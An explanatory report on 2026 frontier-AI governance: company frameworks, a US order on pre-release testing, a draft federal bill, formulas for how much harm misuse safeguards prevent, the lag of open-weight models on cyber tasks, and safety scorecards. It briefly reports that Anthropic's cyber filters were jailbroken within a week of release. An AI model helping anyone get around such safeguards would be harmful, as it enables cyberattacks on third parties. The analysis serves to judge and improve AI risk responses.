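The OpenAI document sets out three tiers each for cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; and loss of control. The top two tiers for cyberattacks and for biological weapons closely follow the High and Critical levels of the Preparedness Framework. When OpenAI accepts a remaining risk, it records its reasons and the foreseeable conditions under which they would no longer hold. That record could help an investigator after an accident, though OpenAI does not promise in the framework to publish it in full.

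OpenAI has committed to deciding at least every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models, and to assessing the whole framework every year. It will publish material changes, with its reasons, within 30 days. It can skip updating a model's report if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if a more capable model is due within a month, or if the model is about as safe as before or safer. The second exception could apply frequently because developers now release new models so often.

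Other parts of the document lack detail. The section on incidents describes how staff detect, investigate and report a problem, but OpenAI commits to meeting "the required deadlines" without listing them. OpenAI writes that it "may solicit" outside experts' views, although the EU Code generally calls for independent evaluation of the riskiest models. The full framework that goes to the EU may be more specific. OpenAI also defines severe harm partly by "greater than 50 fatalities", while California's figure of 50 includes serious injuries. Readers can find these gaps because the law required OpenAI to publish the document.

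### The US order of June 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. In its opening passage, the White House refuses to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". The order sets up a voluntary system for examining the most capable models before release.

Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* describes how the system works. Agencies develop classified tests of cyber capability and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer may then ask the government whether its model qualifies. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to trusted partners, some of whom they choose together. The National Security Agency runs the tests, and agencies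 had until 1 August to design the arrangement, according to the law firms Ropes & Gray (2026) and Latham & Watkins.

The government can see models up to 30 days before their release to other trusted partners, as A&O Shearman's *White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* explains. If those partners then have the model for a month, the government could have it for two months before the public does. News reports described the 30 days less exactly. For example, the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026) describes them as coming before the models' broader release.

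Keeping the tests secret makes it harder for a developer to train a model to pass them, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the government has set a sensible threshold. The tests cover only cyber capability, so a model that was unusually good at biology but ordinary at hacking would not qualify. Biological testing therefore still depends on CAISI's separate agreements.

The order rules out using this system to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", as quoted in Built In's *Trump’s AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained*. PBS reports that Trump cancelled a signing event in May because he disliked an earlier version and did not want to endanger the US lead over China.

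That clause leaves the government's other powers in place, such as the export controls it imposed over Claude Fable 5 later in June. A developer may legally ignore the voluntary system, but it has good reason to keep officials informed if they can restrict a model by other means. Ropes & Gray aptly calls the order "voluntary in form".

One part of the order addresses misuse directly by directing the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. Those prosecutions rely on existing criminal law, which adds no duty for developers.

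### The bill that Anthropic circulated

Because the order is voluntary, most binding duties written for frontier developers in the United States come from the states, though Congress could replace them. On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main AI bill already before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

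The advocates objected that outside evaluators would not need a licence, so a developer might choose a lenient evaluator. They also objected that the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A court hearing would protect developers from arbitrary decisions, but "imminent" is a demanding standard for dangers that officials know mainly from tests. Zero Energy, for example, showed what a model could do with its safeguards off, but it would not have proved that anyone was about to use the model that way.

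The bill would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic called this wording "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it. Developers have a fair argument for one national rule, since separate state laws can impose different deadlines for the same incident. But a federal law that overrode California's and New York's duties without matching them would leave the public with less information than it has now.

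The same issue had already divided opinion on the Great American AI Act. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft in June that included mandatory outside audits, whistleblower protection and possible civil penalties, according to DLA Piper's *US Federal*. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called it the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but judged it "net-negative as written" because it would override so many state laws. Bullock recommended narrowing the override and keeping the rest, which seems the better course because mandatory audits would go further than anything California requires.

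## How to judge whether a response matches a risk

A safeguard can work exactly as its developer intended and still do little about the threat in a government warning. A reader can ask five questions about any response:

1. Does the response address the harm in the warning?
2. Does it come in time?
3. Is it strong enough?
4. Has anyone independent checked it?
5. Is there evidence that harm fell?

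### Using the five questions

To check whether a response addresses the right harm, a reader can write down who the warning describes, what they might do and what kind of model they would use, then identify which step the response would interrupt. The FBI's alert of November 2026 described intruders who mostly used cheap Chinese models. Stricter filters on Claude would not interrupt those attacks, but better login controls would make them harder whichever model the intruders chose. Readers can easily miss a mismatch when a company responds to a warning about misuse with news about alignment.

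A response comes in time if it takes effect before attackers can use the AI ability described in the warning, however long ago the warning appeared. Anthropic had cyber filters in place when it released Fable 5. A plan to repair software within a year would be too late if in six months attackers will have a model that can find the software's flaws.

The strength of a response is harder to judge from what developers publish, which is usually the share of test requests their safeguards block. Some people whose requests are blocked will get help elsewhere, so the safeguards reduce harm by less than that share.

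How much an outside check proves depends on the evaluator's independence and the quality of its tests. An evaluator is more independent if it can choose its own tests, publish a bad result and operate without the developer's money. Even an honest evaluator can mislead the public if its tests measure the wrong thing. In *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Huo (2026) reports doubts about both the field's independence and the state of its science, even as Anthropic and OpenAI expand their work with outside evaluators.

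Showing that a response reduced harm requires a comparison. Suppose a bank adopts a new identity check and its losses to impersonators fall from $10 million to $8 million. If losses at similar banks without the check fall from $10 million to $7 million, the check probably did not cause the improvement. Developers mostly report how many accounts they banned or requests they blocked, which doesn't show whether harm fell. The FBI counts AI-related fraud, but it has no count from an earlier year for comparison.

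### A simple model of added harm

A short formula helps to show whether a response is strong enough:

**Added harm = attempts × rise in success rate due to AI × average loss per success**

In a hypothetical case, criminals make 10,000 attempts a year, and each success causes a loss of $50,000. If AI raises their success rate from 1% to 3%, the added harm is 10,000 × 0.02 × $50,000, or $10 million a year. The 1% of attempts that would have succeeded without AI cause another $5 million in losses, which safeguards on an AI model can't be expected to prevent.

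A safeguard removes only the share of the added harm that it blocks, multiplied by the share of blocked users who do not switch to another model:

**Share of added harm removed = share blocked × (1 − share of blocked users who switch successfully)**

Suppose, in the same invented case, that a developer blocks 90% of misuse but 80% of the people it blocks switch successfully to an alternative. The safeguard then removes 18% of the added harm (0.9 × 0.2), or $1.8 million of the $10 million. The developer could still truthfully announce that it stops nine in ten misusers.

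| Misuse blocked | Blocked users who switch | Added harm removed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 18% |
| 99% | 80% | 19.8% |
| 90% | 40% | 54% |
| 90% | 10% | 81% |

When most blocked users can switch, a better filter achieves little. Raising the share blocked from 90% to 99% would take a lot of work and prevent only another $180,000 of losses. Halving the share who switch would triple the benefit, but one developer can rarely do that alone because that share depends on what other companies release.

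The formula applies only if people who switch to another model get as much help as before. It understates the safeguard's effect if the alternatives are weaker. If the other model raises the success rate by only half as much, each person who switches adds half as much harm, and the safeguard in the main example removes 54% of the added harm instead of 18%.

The formula also assumes that all misusers are equally dangerous, which makes safeguards look better than they are. Those who give up after a refusal are probably the least determined. If the 20% who do not switch would have caused only 5% of the harm, a filter that blocks 90% of misuse prevents 4.5% of the total harm.

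AI can also increase the number of attempts, as when a gang uses it to call ten times as many people. The harm AI adds is then the total harm with AI minus the total without it.

The inputs are often little better than guesses. Nobody knows how many people would attempt a biological attack, and the results of the 2025 laboratory trial of novices were consistent with AI either lowering their success rate or more than doubling it. The formula is still useful for finding which guess matters most. If a conclusion stays the same after a tenfold change in the number of attempts but changes with a small shift in the share of people who switch, researchers should study switching first.

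The formula also leaves out the burden on honest users. If the filter in the example interrupted 400,000 harmless sessions and each interruption cost $5 in lost time, the filter would cost users $2 million to prevent $1.8 million of harm. A safeguard can address the right threat and still cost more than the harm it prevents, although the balance changes if the threat is a mass-casualty weapon.

### How easily attackers can switch

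In cybersecurity, attackers have good alternatives to the leading closed models, which people can use only through the developer's own service. The nonprofit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai (Zhipu AI), on offensive cyber tasks and on biology tasks with both beneficial and harmful uses. The model refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. SaferAI also judged it only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 in those subjects.

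Switching can also save attackers money. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared the price of long simulated attacks on a company network. Each run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model got less far, but an attacker with many weakly defended targets might prefer to run it about 70 times for the price of one Claude run. Johnson (2026) reports in *AI's 'middle class' has gotten dramatically better at hacking* that researchers have become more worried about such cheap, efficient models.

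Open-weight developers can limit access too, but only until they publish the weights. After that, nobody can recall the copies or stop someone from removing the training that makes the model refuse harmful requests. In August 2026, Z.ai was giving only selected security partners access to its next model, GLM-5.3, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). By October, researchers were rating it the best open-weight model for cyber tasks.

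### The six-to-seven-month gap

Safeguards on a closed model matter most while no open-weight model can do the same things. On 16 October 2026, Epoch AI estimated how long that lasts in cybersecurity. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry and Jaeho Lee found that GLM-5.3 scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

They used a cybersecurity version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The general index puts the results of 41 benchmarks on one scale. When several models have been tested on the same two benchmarks, Epoch AI can estimate which one is harder. A model scores higher for doing well on harder benchmarks, so models can be compared even if they were tested on different sets of benchmarks.

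Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that GLM-5.3 scored 160 on the cyber index, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). Claude Mythos Preview, also from April, scored 165. The gap of six to seven months is the time from March and April to October, by which point the best closed models had reached 171.

The combined index is more informative than any one test. Axios reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on the CyberGym benchmark, beating both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. That result alone would suggest there was no gap, though Fable 5's cyber filters may have lowered its score. But the index is also limited, because some models' scores come from only a few tests.

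The result also depends on which dates researchers compare. Z.ai had announced GLM-5.3 by mid-August, four to five months after the closed models it matched. Barry and Lee's figure is longer because they measured to October, and no better open-weight model had appeared in the two months since the announcement. Measuring to the announcement shows how quickly Chinese developers catch up, while measuring to October shows how far behind users of open-weight models were at that time.

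Other researchers have found gaps of three to seven months. AISI put the gap in cyber capabilities at four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the average gap in general ability since January 2026 at four months. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculated on 3 December that the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind in general ability and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind.

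| Estimate | What it covers | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber skills and simulated attacks | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Combined cyber benchmarks | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | About 3 months |

The gaps between open and closed models are larger for cybersecurity, so a general ranking may understate how long closed-model safeguards matter there. CAISI also found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models. The cyber estimates don't apply to biology, where the gap could be longer or shorter.

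Open-weight developers have also repeated at least part of the sudden jump that closed models made in April 2026. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the two models did about equally well on three new simulated networks, although neither completed the hardest. Moonshot AI published Kimi's weights in November, five months after Anthropic released Mythos 5.

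The model of harm can include the gap before an open-weight model catches up. Suppose, in another invented case, that a dangerous ability would add harm at a constant rate for two years, and that a developer blocks 90% of misuse. For the first six months, only 20% of blocked users find an equally good model, so the safeguard removes 72% of the added harm. Then an open-weight model catches up, 80% of blocked users switch, and the safeguard removes 18%. Over the two years, it removes 31.5%. If the open-weight model took a year to catch up, the safeguard would remove 45%.

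Safeguards on closed models mainly give defenders time rather than lasting protection against cyberattacks. Their value depends on how many flaws defenders repair before an open-weight model matches the closed models' capabilities.

Defenders have even less time to protect users from flaws that others have already found. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update. It did this for six releases, at about $1,000 each. Safeguards at Anthropic and OpenAI don't affect that threat, but delivering fixes sooner after publishing them would reduce it.

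### Why averages mislead for rare catastrophes

The formula for added harm gives an average, which is a good guide when there are thousands of similar crimes but can mislead when almost all the harm would come from one event. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an attack that kills a million people. The average is 1,000 deaths a year, but no year would actually have 1,000 deaths. There is a 99% chance that a decade would pass without an attack, and people might reasonably conclude that the warnings had been wrong.

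A thousand separate attacks that each killed one person would have the same average. But police could investigate the early ones, companies could improve their safeguards, and hospitals could cope. A society may never get the chance to learn from a single attack on a million people. This is a good reason to spend more on preventing the catastrophe than its average alone would justify, though it does not show how much more.

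The absence of past attacks is also limited evidence that the risk is low. Even if the chance of an attack were 26% a year, ten years in a row would still pass without one about 5% of the time (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). Ten years without an attack is therefore strong evidence against a risk high enough to cause attacks in most years, but almost no evidence about whether to expect one attack per century.

For biological weapons, readers have to judge a response by evidence about parts of the argument that it works, such as how long skilled testers need to defeat a filter, or whether a DNA supplier catches test orders for hazardous sequences. A count of incidents is unlikely to show harm falling. A developer that publishes such test results deserves more trust than one that only points out that no attack has happened.

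### Risk tolerance and safety cases

Engineers in aviation and nuclear power deal with rare disasters partly by deciding in advance how much risk they will accept. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, apply the same idea to AI developers. A risk tolerance is the most risk a company will accept, stated as a probability and a severity. A hypothetical example is a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that a model contributes to an attack killing at least 1,000 people.

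A developer cannot measure such a small probability directly, so it needs measurable substitutes. Stelling and colleagues recommend pairing a measure of how dangerous the model is, such as its score on a test of laboratory knowledge, with a measure of how well a safeguard works. If the first passes a set level, the second has to reach a matching level, and the developer should explain why those two levels keep the remaining risk within its tolerance. If the developer cannot reach the required level of protection, it should pause.

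If a company stated its risk tolerance as a number, outsiders could argue about whether it is acceptable and would notice if the company raised it. At present they can do neither. All twelve developers in the study score below 25% on defining a tolerance, and none publishes the probability and severity estimates behind its choice of risks. Their thresholds often depend on words such as "severe" or "acceptable".

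Developers would also have to say whether they were counting the total risk to the public or only the risk from attacks that use their own model. Suppose an unprotected model adds a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe and the company's tolerance is 1 in 10,000, so its safeguards have to remove 90% of the risk. If 80% of blocked users can carry out the same attack with another model, even a perfect filter removes only 20% of the risk to the public. The company could still meet its tolerance by counting only attacks that use its own model. Both ways of counting are defensible, but counting only those attacks can make a developer look safe while most of the risk to the public remains.

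Stelling and colleagues describe three common arguments in safety cases, the written arguments that a system is safe enough. A developer can argue that the model lacks the dangerous ability, that safeguards would prevent harm even if the model had it, or that the model is unlikely to attempt anything harmful. The last argument does little to rule out misuse, because in misuse a person supplies the harmful intention.

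Writing the argument down in a safety case lets a critic attack a particular step, which is harder to do with a general assurance that a model is safe. But a very low risk estimate depends on the argument being right. Suppose a safety case puts the risk at 1 in 100,000, but there is a 1% chance that the argument contains a serious mistake, in which case the risk is 1 in 100. The overall risk is then about 1 in 9,100, eleven times the stated figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possible mistake. Using an outside reviewer to reduce the chance of a mistake may therefore do more good than making the estimate more precise.

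### What the outside scorecards grade

Two organisations publish detailed comparisons of developers' safety practices. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, from testing for dangerous capabilities to protecting whistleblowers. Seven experts reviewed the evidence the institute had collected up to 3 June 2026. They graded the areas they knew best, and the institute averaged their grades.

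SaferAI, where Stelling worked, rates only the written safety frameworks. Its researchers scored twelve of them against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as nuclear power. They gave equal weight to how a company identifies risks, how it analyses them, how it treats them and who is responsible. A firm commitment scores higher than a phrase such as "we may consider".

The table gives both sets of results, with grades from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) for comparison. A dash means the organisation did not rate the company.

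| Company | Index, winter 2025 | Index, summer 2026 | SaferAI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) | 34% |
| OpenAI | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.08) | C (2.01) | 20% |
| Meta | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) | 21% |
| Z.ai | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) | – |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) | – |
| xAI | D (1.17) | F (0.65) | 16% |
| DeepSeek | D (1.02) | F (0.47) | – |
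| Mistral | – | F (0.33) | – |

Small changes in these grades mean little. OpenAI fell from C+ to C because its score dropped by 0.03, crossing the 2.3 boundary between the two grades. Larger differences, such as xAI's fall and the gap between the top three companies and the rest, are more informative.

SaferAI's percentages look worse than the letter grades because they measure companies against an ideal drawn from much older industries. The median score was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 51%, so developers could improve a lot just by adopting what others already do. The scores are also becoming outdated. Anthropic's score applies to its May 2025 policy, which the company has since replaced.

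SaferAI acknowledges that it grades documents, which may not reflect what a company does. For example, xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a report. Conversely, a company with good private practices and a vague document would score lower than its practices deserve. SaferAI also checks whether a framework contains a process, not whether the process is good, so a developer could score well for a threshold that it had set too high to catch anything. SaferAI disclosed that it helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%, but its involvement still matters when interpreting the ratings.

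The Future of Life Institute considers models' results on safety benchmarks and a record of serious incidents, as well as documents. But it relies mainly on what companies choose to publish, and it cannot verify their claims. Four of the nine companies did not answer its questionnaire. The institute also campaigns on AI risk, although it leaves the grading to its panel. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) notes that the scores do not certify how safely a particular model performs in use.

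An overall grade can also hide what a reader cares about. For someone worried about criminals, the most relevant grades are the institute's for risk assessment, which cover capability tests, trials of human uplift and outside testing. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all received a C+ there. Anthropic's grade for its safety framework rose from C+ to B- in the same period that it dropped its promise to pause, a retreat the institute criticised. More detail elsewhere may have outweighed the lost promise, but a reader who saw only the grade would not know that Anthropic had dropped it.

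A newer tracker examines how models behave instead of what companies write. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports large differences in how safely leading models act as autonomous agents, with open-weight models doing worst. This evidence is more closely tied to harm, but it cannot show whether fewer people became victims, and no scorecard yet measures that.

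### Are the warnings inflated?

Government agencies, like security firms and AI companies, can gain from warnings. An agency may receive more money or new powers, and larger developers might welcome rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow.

*The Offensive Frontier* (2026), a report by the large US government contractor Booz Allen, shows why people are suspicious. It announces that "autonomous offensive cyber has arrived" and introduces a Cyber Weapon Index to rank AI models. It also urges the United States to speed up its AI-based defences and secure "cyber overmatch", work the company could hope to be paid for. That gives Booz Allen a motive to exaggerate, which is a reason to check its claims but not to reject them. The report also cites real events, including the Hugging Face break-in.

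The security specialist Adrian Sanabria made a more careful objection in September in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index* (2026). He accepts that attackers use AI to improve phishing messages, copy websites and carry out parts of an attack, but he had seen no increase in the use of zero-days, which feature in the most alarming warnings. He attributes this to criminals wanting easy money, which they can still get by exploiting flaws several years old. The attacks of that autumn mostly fit his account, since intruders relied on familiar weaknesses. They also fit his prediction that criminals would adopt AI quickly once it could carry out a whole attack.

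In October, a series of critical flaws became public, including one in the programming language PHP, and some people called the month "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes this as the moment when the cyber risks of AI models began to materialise. He also suggests that the strain on security teams may be a sign that the system was working, because more people were finding and repairing flaws. A rise in published flaws may therefore mean that attackers have more to exploit, or that defenders are finding the flaws first.

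The warnings would look exaggerated if dated forecasts failed much more often than their stated probabilities imply, if investigators found that AI made little difference in incidents officials had called AI-enabled, or if larger trials with current models found no uplift. They would look justified if break-ins rose faster among organisations that AI agents target than among similar organisations they don't target, or if novices with AI in a fair trial completed attacks that the comparison group could not.

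A successful warning can look like a false alarm. If organisations disconnect their old systems and the predicted attacks never come, sceptics will say there was no danger. The best way to tell whether the danger was real is to compare organisations that acted with those that did not. If neither group suffers attacks, the warning was probably exaggerated or early.

### Are the responses too slow?

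Other critics think the main problem is that developers and governments respond too slowly. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model became too dangerous. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on its panel, thinks companies have backed away from releasing a system only when its safeguards match its capabilities. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concludes that the voluntary system has begun to weaken before governments have created a lasting alternative.

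Governments face delays too. When the Five Eyes agencies warned in June that AI would transform cyber threats within months, infighting in Washington and confusion in the industry over how to measure the risk were slowing preparations, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). Without an agreed measurement, an organisation will struggle to agree on when to act.

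Developers can fairly reply that the index stopped collecting evidence in early June, before they took most of their 2026 actions. Since then, OpenAI has paused training twice, and Anthropic has postponed a training run and held back general releases. Neither company waited for rivals to agree, and both restricted their models' most dangerous cyber abilities from the start. These actions show they can move quickly, though the pauses were short and each company set its own terms.

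Dates would do more to settle this dispute than statements of intent. For each dangerous ability, a reader could compare four dates: when a model first showed it in a test, when safeguards passed an outside check, when the public got access, and when an open-weight model matched it. Responses are keeping pace if the outside check comes before public access and defenders finish the most urgent repairs before the open-weight model arrives. They are lagging if the check or the repairs come late, or if the time between the first test result and the open-weight model shrinks faster than defenders can speed up their work.

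The response to the Mythos models' abilities has a mixed record. Anthropic had filters ready for the public release in June, but a jailbreak followed within a week. By November, an open-weight model had caught up with Mythos 5 on some tests. In late May, open-source maintainers had fixed only a small share of the serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them. A count of those still unfixed in November would show whether the safeguards gave maintainers enough time.
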